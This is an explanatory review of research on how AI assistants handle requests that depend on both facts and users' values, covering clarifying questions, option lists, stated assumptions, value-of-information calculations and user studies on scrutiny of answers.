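# How AI assistants should answer requests that mix facts and values

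## Requests that mix facts and values, and four ways to answer them

People use AI assistants to look things up and to help them make decisions. A request for help with a decision is often a mixed request, meaning that the best answer depends on both facts and the user's values. An assistant can usually find or estimate the facts, but it cannot look up the user's values unless the user has already stated them.

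Suppose a user describes two job offers to an AI assistant and asks which to take. Job A pays $12,000 a year more than job B, but its office is an hour's drive from the user's home, while job B is fifteen minutes away.

Much of this is a matter of fact. Suppose that tax takes $3,000 of the extra salary and that fuel and parking take another $2,400. Job A then leaves the user $6,600 a year better off, but it adds an hour and a half of driving to every working day, or 330 hours over a year of 220 working days. Anyone can check these figures, but they don't settle whether $6,600 is worth 330 hours. A parent who wants to be home before the children's bedtime and a graduate with a loan to pay off can agree on every number and still choose different jobs, without either making a mistake.

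Doctors have argued about this division for decades. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* quotes D. M. Eddy, who split a medical decision into two steps. The first is a question of facts, which evidence should answer, and the second is a question of personal values, which the patient should answer. The steps overlap somewhat, since values also affect which facts are worth finding. An assistant that works out the user's take-home pay to the dollar but never mentions the driving has already favored job A, even though it has made no factual error.

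### Preference-sensitive requests

A request is preference-sensitive when its best answer differs between well-informed users because their priorities differ. The term comes from medicine, and Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, trace it to the American physician John Wennberg, who compared medical care across Vermont towns in the early 1970s. Neighbouring communities differed widely in how much care people received, and differences in illness did not seem to explain it. Wennberg later worked with doctors in Maine to find out why surgery for an enlarged prostate was common in some places and rare in others. Some doctors operated early because they believed it would prevent worse trouble later, while others saw surgery as a way to relieve symptoms and avoided it where they could.

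The operation made urination easier, but it carried a higher risk of incontinence and sexual dysfunction than doctors had realized. Men differ in how they weigh those outcomes. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* recounts that most decisions depended on how the urologist weighed them.

In *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, Wennberg (2002) calls a condition preference-sensitive when "two or more medically acceptable options exist" and the choice should depend on the patient's preferences. He contrasts this with effective care, such as beta blockers after a heart attack, which involves no serious tradeoff and which nearly every eligible patient should get. His standard example of a preference-sensitive condition is early-stage breast cancer. Survival is about the same whether surgeons remove the whole breast (mastectomy) or only the tumour (lumpectomy), but mastectomy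 means losing the breast, while lumpectomy can mean radiation or chemotherapy and living with the risk that the cancer returns in the same place.

The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care*, a brief from the research group that Wennberg founded, describes a reporter's visit to Rapid City, South Dakota, where almost no women had lumpectomies. The reporter found that one surgeon performed virtually all the breast cancer operations. The surgeon strongly favoured mastectomy and did not offer his patients the alternative. They received what sounded like a medical answer, but it contained a value judgement that they had no chance to notice. An assistant that replies "take job A" can do the same on a smaller matter.

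*How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* says that every choice is preference-sensitive to some degree, since a patient can always opt for doing nothing, but that some choices are much more so than others. Treatment for a broken hip is among the least preference-sensitive, and the Dartmouth Atlas Project lists surgical repair as having no alternatives. The job request would also become less preference-sensitive if job A left the user only $500 a year better off for the same 330 hours. Hardly anyone would take it for the money, so "take job B" would suit nearly every user. The term "preference-sensitive" is most useful for requests where a sizeable share of reasonable people would choose each option.

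### Ambiguity and scientific uncertainty

Two other kinds of request also lack a single obvious answer, and it is easy to confuse them with preference-sensitive ones.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?" Different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, so the answer depends on which version the user means. The question is underspecified because it leaves out information the assistant needs to answer well. Once the user names the year, the answer is the same for everyone, whatever their values.

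The job request is also underspecified, but here the user has left out a priority. Some facts may be missing too, since the 330 hours would shrink considerably if job A allows two days a week at home. If the user had added "I would give up a lot of money to be home by six", the request would include that priority. The choice would still be preference-sensitive, because another user with the same two offers might feel the opposite.

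With both requests, an assistant that gives a single best guess has to make what Su and Cardie call hidden assumptions about what the user wants. Asking the user is simpler in the case of Annie, because they probably know at once which film they meant. Someone choosing between jobs may never have thought about how much an hour of their evening is worth. This is Emanuel and Emanuel's main objection to any scheme in which the expert supplies facts and the client supplies ready-made values. People are often unsure what they want, and they can change their minds on reflection.

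Scientific uncertainty is different again, because the user's priorities have no bearing on the answer. Suppose a user asks which of two new drugs lowers blood pressure more, and nobody has run a trial that compares them. A trial would settle the question, but until someone runs one, the assistant can only say that the evidence is missing.

Medical writers do not always distinguish a lack of evidence from preference-sensitivity. Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick (2009), in *Dual equipoise shared decision making*, count care as preference-sensitive when evidence that one treatment is better either does not exist or does not distinguish between the options. That definition covers ignorance as well as real tradeoffs. The two can occur together. The Dartmouth Atlas Project treats both early breast cancer and early prostate cancer as preference-sensitive, although the evidence on survival is good for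 the first and much weaker for the second. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* distinguishes more clearly between cases where evidence is scarce and cases where it is abundant but patients differ over how desirable the outcomes are.

The narrower definition is more useful for an assistant because the remedies differ. Better forecasting helps a user who lacks information, but not one who knows all the figures and is still torn. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) write in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, "More detailed prediction does not resolve uncertainty about values."

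### Five replies to the job request

The simplest reply is a plain recommendation, which gives one answer without mentioning the values behind it. It is the baseline for comparing the other strategies.

> Take job A. It would leave you with about $6,600 a year more than job B after tax and driving costs, and your next salary will probably be based on this one.

This reply contains no false statements, but its advice is wrong for a user who would happily pay $6,600 to avoid the drive, and it gives that user no hint of where the advice went wrong.

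The assistant can instead ask a clarifying question, that is, a question about the user's situation or priorities that comes before any answer.

> Job A would leave you about $6,600 a year better off, but you would drive an hour and a half more each working day. Which would be harder for you to give up, the money or the time?

It can also lay out options with tradeoffs: a list of the choices with what each one gains and gives up, and no recommendation.

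> Job A would leave you with about $6,600 more a year and a higher salary to bargain from later, but you would drive two hours a day. With Job B you would drive half an hour a day, so you would have about 330 more hours a year to yourself but less money to spend or save.

A conditional recommendation goes a step further and gives advice for each priority.

> Job A is the better choice if you care most about money, and job B is better if you care most about free time. As a rough guide, job A pays you about $20 for each extra hour on the road.

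Finally, the assistant can recommend one job and add a stated value assumption, a sentence explaining which priority the assistant assumed in making the recommendation.

> I recommend job A. After tax and driving costs, it would leave you with about $6,600 a year more than job B. I'm assuming this money matters more to you than an extra hour and a half at home each working day.

This last reply differs from the plain recommendation by little more than one sentence. Users can act on the advice straight away if they share the assumption, and they know what to object to if they don't.

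All four strategies involve value judgements by the assistant. The list of options above, for example, leaves out job security and the quality of the colleagues. The conditional recommendation covers only money and time, so it doesn't help a user who mainly wants interesting work.

Researchers classify language models' replies in overlapping ways, mostly for requests that lack a fact. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on AI agents that do research for a user, has three classes: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing that anything was missing. These correspond roughly to the clarifying question, the stated value assumption and the plain recommendation. *It Depends* (2025) has a class for hedged replies such as "if you meant X", which have the form of a conditional recommendation. However, the condition in these replies is about what the user's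 words refer to, which a user can check more easily than their own priorities.

The closest older parallel is in medicine. Emanuel and Emanuel described what four kinds of doctor might say to the same patient, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. The paternalistic doctor gives something close to a plain recommendation, telling her that "a few months of hardship now are worth the potential added years". The informative doctor sets out the treatments with their survival figures and recommends none. The interpretive doctor first talks with her about what she wants, then suggests radiation without chemotherapy. The deliberative doctor, whom Emanuel and Emanuel prefer, also tries to persuade her that some health-related values are worthier than others. None of the four assistant strategies includes trying to change the user's values, for example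 by arguing them out of caring about money.

Emanuel and Emanuel thought different manners suited different cases. They accepted paternalism in an emergency, when there is no time to talk, and the informative manner in a walk-in clinic, where a doctor who sees a patient only once has little chance to learn what the patient values. A first conversation with an assistant is often more like a visit to a walk-in clinic than a long acquaintance with a family doctor.

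An assistant can also combine strategies. Their interpretive doctor does so: he names the priorities he thinks he has heard, recommends a treatment that fits them, and ends with "Do I understand you?" For the job request, a provisional answer followed by one question might read:

> I lean towards job A because I'm assuming the extra $6,600 a year matters more to you than the driving time. Is that right, or would you rather have more time in the evenings?

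If the assistant answers before asking a clarifying question, the user can stop reading after the answer. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a test set of conversations in which an assistant answers from retrieved documents, how much the assistant says before asking depends on the number of possible meanings. With two or three, the example reply briefly describes or answers each, then asks which one the user meant. With four to eight, it only lists them before asking, and with more than eight, it just asks. "Who played Annie?" could refer to three versions, so naming all three actresses takes few words. Priorities are harder to count, because even two, such as money and time, can be weighed in any proportion.

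### Standards of comparison

The most important standard is whether the choice fits the user's priorities. In the job example, a user who values an hour at home at well over $20 should choose job B, other things being equal, and a user who values it at much less should choose job A. Judging this requires an independent measure of what the user values, which is difficult if the conversation helps to form those values. Elwyn and colleagues describe decision support for patients as partly a process of "constructing preferences", so a questionnaire that users fill in beforehand may not capture what they would want after thinking it over.

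Satisfaction is much easier to measure, since researchers can ask users about it, but it is a weaker guide. A user may like a confident "take job A" and later regret the commute. Di Palma and colleagues similarly warn that higher trust in a medical AI system is not a benefit in itself, because persuasive design can raise trust without improving understanding.

Every strategy also takes some of the user's time and effort and causes some annoyance. *It Depends* notes the tradeoff between a reply's usefulness and the mental effort it demands, and uses the reply's length as a proxy for that effort. Length is a fair measure for a list of options, but it works less well for a clarifying question, which may take seconds to read and hours of uncomfortable thought to answer.

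Scrutiny of the answer means how carefully the user checks it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, built everyday decisions that show why scrutiny needs its own standard. Each part of a decision paired a hard constraint, which the answer had to satisfy, with a preference the user had not yet stated. For a smart lock, the constraint was installation within a week, and the preference was whether to fit the lock oneself or have someone else do it. An answer can respect the preference and still miss the deadline. Similarly, an assistant might take full account of a user's wish for free evenings and get the tax on job A wrong. Researchers can therefore record unchanged acceptance, meaning that the user takes the answer as given, right or wrong, but a high rate is good only if the answers are correct.

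The remaining standard is the user's control over the decision, which can be understood in more than one way. If control means choosing from a full list of options without pressure, then presenting options with tradeoffs gives the user the most control. Emanuel and Emanuel thought this definition was too limited. On their account, a person who chooses freely among treatments but has never examined what they want from them is not yet fully in charge of the choice. By that measure, a good question about evenings and money could give the user more control than a complete list, even though the assistant decides what to ask.

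## What decision theory says about asking, listing options and recommending

A clarifying question can improve the user's choice, but the user has to read it, think about it and reply. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to weigh that benefit against the friction cost. It uses the value of information, which is how much better the expected outcome becomes when someone learns something before choosing. For a question, the calculation is:

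> Value of the question = expected result of choosing after the answer − expected result of the best choice without it

An assistant should ask a clarifying question if the value of the information it would gain outweighs the friction of asking, and otherwise answer straight away. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI assistants and traces the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

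### A question about the two jobs

Suppose 70% of the users who send the job request care mostly about pay and the other 30% care mostly about time. The table shows how well each job would suit each group, scored out of ten. The figures are all invented.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-minded users (70%) | 10 | 6 |
| Time-minded users (30%) | 3 | 9 |

An assistant that cannot tell the two kinds of user apart should recommend job A to everyone, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9. Recommending job B to everyone would score 6.9. If the assistant knew each user's priority, it would recommend job B to the time-minded users, and the expected score would rise to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. Asking about priorities can therefore raise the expected score by at most 1.8.

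Real answers are less reliable. Suppose that users' answers reveal the right priority 80% of the time. Then 62% of users answer "pay", and job A is clearly the better recommendation for them. The other 38% answer "time". This group includes 14% of all users who actually prioritize pay, but job B is still better for the group as a whole. The expected score is now 8.78, so asking the question adds 0.88, about half as much as it would if answers were always right. If answers were right less than about 61% of the time, asking would add nothing, because the assistant should recommend job A whatever the user replied.

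A question is also worth nothing if every plausible user would choose the same option. In the version of the request where job A leaves the user only $500 a year better off, pay-minded users might now score job A at 6 and job B at 7. The assistant is still unsure of the user's priorities, but it should recommend job B whatever they are.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove the general result that a question helps only when some answer would change the assistant's recommendation. The assistant's beliefs before asking must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after each possible answer, so if it would recommend the same thing whatever the answer, asking doesn't change the expected score. Leaving aside the friction of asking, a question's value is never negative, since the assistant can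 always ignore the answer.

The value of asking also depends on what the user has already said. If they mention a student loan and the assistant becomes 95% sure that they are pay-minded, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.3. The value peaks at 2.4 when the probability is 60%, where the two jobs have equal expected scores. An assistant that doesn't notice that the best choice depends on the user acts as if it were certain, so it will see no reason to ask.

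### The other strategies on the same scale

When the assistant lists options with tradeoffs, the result depends on how well users choose for themselves. Let *a* be the share of users who pick the job that suits them, and assume it is the same in both groups. Pay-minded users then average 6 + 4*a* and time-minded users 3 + 6*a*, for an overall average of 5.1 + 4.6*a*. The list beats the plain recommendation only if *a* exceeds about 0.61. If users picked at random, the list would average 7.4, which is worse than telling everyone to take job A.

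The same 61% appeared in the calculation for asking questions, because both strategies depend on how often someone matches the user to the right job. But an assistant that asks can still recommend job A if the answers are too unreliable to use.

With a conditional recommendation, users place themselves in one of the branches. If they do this as accurately as they would answer a question, the conditional recommendation scores the same as asking and saves them a reply. However, covering *k* two-way priorities can take up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> branches, compared with *k* questions, so three priorities can need eight branches and five can need 32. The assistant can merge branches that lead to the same advice, but a user with several priorities may still have a lot to read.

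If the assistant recommends job A and states the value assumption behind it, time-minded users have a reason to reject the recommendation. If a share *f* of them switch to job B and nobody else does, the expected score is 7.9 + 1.8*f*. When all of them switch, the score is 9.7, the same as with perfect knowledge, and only 30% of users have to do anything. If answering a question lowers the user's score by 0.5 and reading one extra sentence doesn't lower it, asking would score 9.2 with perfect answers. Stating the assumption would do better than that if more than 72% of time-minded users switched. If answers are right 80% of the time, asking scores 8.28, and stating the assumption does better if more than about 21% of time-minded users switch.

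This comparison is too favorable to stating the assumption, because some pay-minded users might also switch by mistake, losing 4 points each. If 80% of time-minded users and 20% of pay-minded users switched, the score would be 8.78, the same as for a question with 80% accurate answers. The arithmetic therefore can't show which of the four strategies is best. That depends on how many people each one leads to the wrong job and how much trouble it causes users.

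### Horvitz's two thresholds

Designers of earlier software faced a similar decision. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists twelve principles for programs that offer help without waiting for a command. They include allowing for uncertainty about the user's goals, considering how much a needless interruption would bother the user, and making the program easy to dismiss.

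His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned each email the user opened and could help schedule any meeting the email mentioned. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut could then do nothing, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Horvitz gave each of these actions two scores, one for when the user wanted the help and one for when they didn't. Each action's expected score, plotted against the probability that the user wants help, is a straight line. Acting is best when that probability is high and doing nothing is best when it is low. Asking is usually best in between, since an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, the other between asking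 and acting.

For the job request, if the user's answers are perfectly reliable and asking carries a friction penalty of 0.6, the assistant should recommend job B when the probability that the user is pay-minded is below 15%, job A when it is above 90%, and ask in between. A higher penalty narrows the range in which asking is worthwhile.

Horvitz's thresholds also change with the user's situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, so it can act when less sure. LookOut came with default scores, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly.

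Another principle is to do less under uncertainty, but to do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish. An assistant that lists options with tradeoffs similarly does part of the task and leaves the choice to the user.

### Chatbots that answer too soon

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) argues that chatbots ask too few questions because of how developers train them. Annotators usually compare single replies, so they don't see the better answer that a question would have led to. A reply that only asks a question may then look less helpful than one that attempts an answer.

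To find out how often this matters, they used GPT-4 to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It labelled more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning that they lacked an important factor and were difficult to answer well without it. One user asked where to park near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend barely talked to them anymore.

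The 23% figure is unreliable. When Herlihy and colleagues tested the classifier on artificial queries with known labels, it was correct 62% of the time overall and found only 14% of the critically underspecified queries. The label covers missing facts as well as missing priorities, so the figure does not show how many requests are preference-sensitive.

GPT-4 usually answered even the critically underspecified queries directly. Herlihy and colleagues tested the consequences with simulated users who wanted a film that met up to four requirements but didn't mention all of them. They scored each reply by the share of requirements the recommended films met. Asking up to three questions scored zero on the first turn but led to better recommendations on the second, especially when the original request gave one requirement or none.

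Hedged replies, which gave different recommendations for different cases, scored lower than direct answers on the first turn, partly because the scoring averaged over every film in the reply, as if the user would choose among them at random. In practice, a user who wants a comedy can skip the thrillers. In the job example, a list also does worse than a plain recommendation if the user chooses from it at random.

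Replies that asked clarifying questions were the shortest on average. When a request lacked critical information, direct answers were the longest, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra recommendations. Telling the model to ask about important missing factors and otherwise answer directly improved results for vague requests and made little difference for complete ones.

### Estimating the value of a question

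In more recent work, assistants estimate the value of each question before asking it. Dong and colleagues use a language model to assign a probability to each thing the user might want. The model then predicts the possible answers to a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question and works out how each answer would change those probabilities. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result. It stops asking questions when no result is above zero.

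Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping from vague requests. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so extra questions were more worthwhile in diagnosis. They compared their method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

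The assistant using this rule did worse than the alternatives when the penalty for each question was high. On the combined animal and disease task, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do no worse on average than never asking, so the assistant must have overestimated the value of its questions. The models' probabilities were indeed less reliable for diseases than for animals.

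Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, REVOIR, works in a similar way but also allows for the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer. It keeps several guesses about what the user means, simulates a reply to each question it could ask under each guess, and scores the answer it would then give. Friction is zero for messages up to a set number of words, then rises steadily to 1 at twice that number.

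One of their tests used ambiguous factual questions, much like "Who played Annie?" They compared REVOIR with a version that chose clarifying questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty, whether or not this improved the answer. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 after an average of 5.6 questions. The other version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The gains were modest, since the model scored 0.49 without asking anything and only 0.62 when the researchers showed it the reference answer.

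REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct a wrong answer. With the smallest word budget, it averaged one question and 1.25 corrections per conversation and scored 0.56. When its first answer was final, it asked almost two questions and scored 0.54. The same reasoning supports answering first and stating the assumed values when mistakes are easy to correct, because users whose priorities the assistant guessed correctly don't have to reply. Advice about which job to take is easy to correct only until the user turns down the other offer.

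A second test, closer to a mixed request, had the assistant plan cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

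On the factual questions, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering at once than with any method that could ask. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named the actors from several versions. The scoring did not penalize long answers, but this reply is still sensible because *a* is close to 1 when users know which film they meant. For the two jobs, *a* would probably be lower.

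In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask valuable questions without having to calculate their value each time. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request for an image. The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. Some simulated users answered every question, while others could lose patience at any point.

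With patient users, the assistant recovered 28% of the hidden details before training and 78% after training with such users, using the same number of questions. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 15% before training and 14% after, so the training had improved its questions, not its guesses. Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit. When tested with impatient users, the version trained with them recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the version trained with patient users. Both versions stopped too early when they could decide how many questions to ask, perhaps because the number had been fixed during training.

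The improvement also held with human users. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 participants try to recreate photographs with the trained and untrained assistants, answering the assistants' questions for as long as they liked. The trained assistant's images matched the photographs slightly better, and participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with it, compared with 4.9 with the untrained assistant.

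### Testing the assumptions

The worked example depends on scores that no assistant has. If time-minded users scored job A at 6 instead of 3, the maximum value of a question would fall from 1.8 to 0.9. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a known target, such as a correct diagnosis or a hidden detail. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that counting recovered details doesn't show how much each one matters to the user.

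Friction is hard to measure too, and it has to be in the same units as the scores. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question, which they call a first approximation, while Herlihy and colleagues count words. These measures can conflict. In the photograph study, people who used the trained assistant answered fewer questions and finished each image in 440 seconds instead of 534, but their conversations ran to 267 words instead of 195. Experiments with people, such as the one Zheng and colleagues ran with 180 participants, are a better guide to how much friction questions cause than any of these formulas.

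For a large decision, the exact amount of time and annoyance that questions cause may not matter much. Ten minutes of questions is little time if the choice affects 330 hours a year. A question about the two jobs is more likely to fail because the user can't answer it reliably than because it takes too long. For a choice of film, the time and annoyance could easily outweigh the benefit.

The formula also assumes that users already have fixed priorities and that a question only reveals them. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or request examples or an explanation. Nobody could state a preference on all ten straight away. Requests for examples led to a preference 85% of the time, and requests for explanations 75% of the time.

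This result favors listing options over asking in some cases. Someone who can't say how much they value free time might recognize the better job when they see a week in each job laid out. Their choice from a list would then be more reliable than their answer to a question. Saracay and colleagues also built simulated shoppers who had to discover their preferences during the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when given the full preferences at the start, but only 28% of these shoppers ended up with the right item after five turns.

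Preferences can also change. According to *PrefDisco* (2025), a test of whether models tailor their reasoning to the user, the same person's preferences can shift from one problem to the next, so an assistant can't assume that a user who chose the cheaper flight will choose the better-paid job. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a test of coding assistants, includes simulated users who revise their requirements partway through.

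The assistant may cause some of these changes. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) warns that suggestions shape users' preferences and recommends presenting suggestions as provisional. If a question about evenings at home makes a user care more about them, the user's scores for the two jobs change. The formula doesn't specify whether to use the scores from before or after the question.

Finally, most of these results come from simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. Changing only the model that played the user moved the assistant's success rate from 67% to 76%. With American participants, the assistant succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it always failed with simulated users, and 39% of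 the time on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Among Americans, simulated users matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely than speakers of Standard American English.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR still performed well when simulated users dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." They also had nine people read conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Several of those answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. Real users may therefore let a wrong assumption pass more often than simulated ones do, which would make *f* lower than the simulations suggest.

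## Experiments in which the assistant asks questions first

A clarifying question can change how people treat the answer that follows, and this effect is easy to miss in tests with simulated users. The fullest evidence comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues with 180 participants. The questions were about preferences, and some of the answers contained errors that participants could catch.

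### Everyday decisions with planted errors

Participants used a chat assistant to choose earbuds for cycling, fit a smart lock, plan a night in New York, rent an apartment, buy a car or arrange a group dinner. Each person worked through three of these six scenarios. For half of them the assistant answered straight away, and for the other half it asked two questions first.

Each scenario had three parts, each with its own requirement and preference. The earbuds, for instance, had to let in outside sound, and the question about them offered a choice between a pair that couldn't fall off but clamped to the head for the whole ride and a pair that fitted in a pocket but could come loose on a rough road. Neither option was right or wrong, so the question resembles one about money and free evenings.

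Language models wrote the paragraphs of each answer in advance, which let the researchers control where the errors appeared. Every participant saw one correct answer and two that each broke a requirement. One faulty answer about the smart lock relied on a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive, a week past the deadline. Participants could find every error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

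Participants liked the questions. Average satisfaction with the assistant was 5.3 out of 7 in the group that was asked questions and 4.9 in the group that wasn't. Participants' feeling that the assistant understood what mattered to them rose from 4.9 to 5.4. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort.

They also checked the answers less. Average reading time fell from 81 seconds to 55, and time spent evaluating the answer afterwards fell from 81 seconds to 60. Reading time fell for correct answers too, so the difference wasn't only due to one group spending longer puzzling over errors. The table shows how often participants accepted an answer unchanged.

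| Answers accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
| Error in a part the assistant asked about | – | 60% |
| Error in the part it didn't ask about | – | 43% |

Questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty answers by about the same amount. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so participants seem to have become readier to accept any answer while remaining about as good at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Whether this does harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two answers in three were faulty. If only one in ten were faulty and people behaved the same way, questions would lead users to accept about 14 more correct answers and about one more faulty answer out of every hundred answers given.

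The last two rows compare errors near a question, meaning in a part of the answer the assistant had asked about, with errors elsewhere. Both kinds of faulty answer followed the preferences the participant had just stated, but participants accepted 60% of those with an error near a question and only 43% of the others. The 43% is close to the 39% in the group without questions, so nearly all the extra acceptance of faulty answers involved errors near a question. Participants were also less likely to name the error in their written requests when it was near a question (23%) than when it wasn't (37%).

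Suppose an assistant asks the user with two job offers whether pay or free time matters more, and then gets the tax on job A wrong. A user who has just answered "pay" may be less likely to check the pay figure than one who never discussed it. Users who vaguely suspect an error may still leave it in. At the end of the experiment, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants who had only suspected a problem kept the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing.

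### Asking and tailoring

The two groups differed in more than the questions. When participants answered a question, the assistant's recommendation followed their answer. For every part without a question, the software picked one of the two preferences at random.

A random pick suits the participant half the time, so an answer suited them on all three parts about one time in eight when the assistant asked no questions, and one time in two when it did. People who were asked no questions had more reason to want changes, whether or not they saw an error. They asked for a change as a matter of taste after 19% of answers, compared with 11% in the other group.

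The comparison of near and far errors has the same weakness. Paragraphs in the parts the assistant had asked about always fitted the participant's preference, while those in the remaining part fitted it only half the time. People may read a recommendation they dislike more closely and so find the error, so better fit alone could explain the difference between 60% and 43%.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the questions and the tailored answer as one technique, since real assistants supply both together, and they suspect that each contributes. As evidence that being asked has a separate effect, they cite that participants felt less need to double-check the whole answer and had fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of. This evidence is weak, because an answer that suits someone can also seem to need less checking. Familiarity may also play a part, since participants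 had already thought about two of the three parts before they read the answer.

A third group could help separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting tailored answers. Researchers could survey its members' preferences a week earlier, then give them tailored answers without any questions from the assistant. If they checked the answers as little as the people who were asked questions, tailoring would be the likely cause.

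The random picks also make answering straight away look worse than it would be in practice. A real assistant that doesn't ask can guess the more common preference. In the invented example where 70% of users care mostly about pay, that guess would be right for 70% of them.

The combined effect still matters to developers, because users who get both questions and a tailored answer will probably check the answer less, whatever the reason. Zheng and colleagues suggest, without having tested either idea, that assistants should run extra checks on the parts they asked about or, after answering, prompt users to compare the answer with the requirements.

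The errors in the experiment were also fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements. Many users would probably miss a factual error such as a wrong tax figure, whether or not the assistant asked questions first. On the other hand, people may check more carefully when they will actually live in the apartment or drive the car, which nobody in the experiment had to do.

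### Health questions

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies by Google researchers in which 163 people in the United States asked AI models about real health problems of their own. The assistant mostly asked for facts, such as whether the user had recently had an infection, surgery or an injury. Users can answer such questions without weighing anything up, so the results apply more directly to underspecified requests than to preference-sensitive ones.

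In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions of an assistant. One gave an answer immediately and then asked questions. The other asked at least four questions before it answered, and eight participants preferred it. One participant compared it to talking to a doctor and felt more confident because it asked for more information "before jumping right into an answer".

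The second study used longer answers, with questions at the end or in the middle. This time only one participant in ten answered the assistant's questions directly. The others often hadn't noticed them or didn't think they needed to reply. One took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Participants still said they valued the long answers, so the researchers looked for a layout that would combine long answers with questions people would respond to.

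The chosen layout had two columns, with the conversation and the assistant's questions on the left and the best answer so far on the right. In the third study, six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column with the answer above the questions. Those four found it simpler to have the answer directly below what they had typed. Everyone wanted the provisional answer visible from the start, and some people who saw a version with the answer collapsed didn't realize they could open it.

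In the fourth study, 130 people each discussed a health question with the two-column assistant and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Google had built it from, in random order and for at least three minutes each. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, while the two-column assistant asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its own.

When participants rated each assistant separately, they were more satisfied with the new one's helpfulness, its questions, how well it tailored its answers, how well it understood their goals, and how efficiently it gave them useful information. When they compared the two directly, they still preferred it on the first four points but had no overall preference on efficiency, ease of use, or which assistant they would choose next time.

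The questions lengthened some conversations more than others. People who wanted to know the cause of their symptoms took an average of 5.0 turns with the new assistant and 3.3 with the old one. For other health questions, such as how to manage a known condition, the averages were 3.4 and 4.4, a difference that could be due to chance. These requests often involve a choice between treatments, so they are closer to mixed requests. Some participants in the second study who preferred the ordinary model also said their needs didn't require narrowing down.

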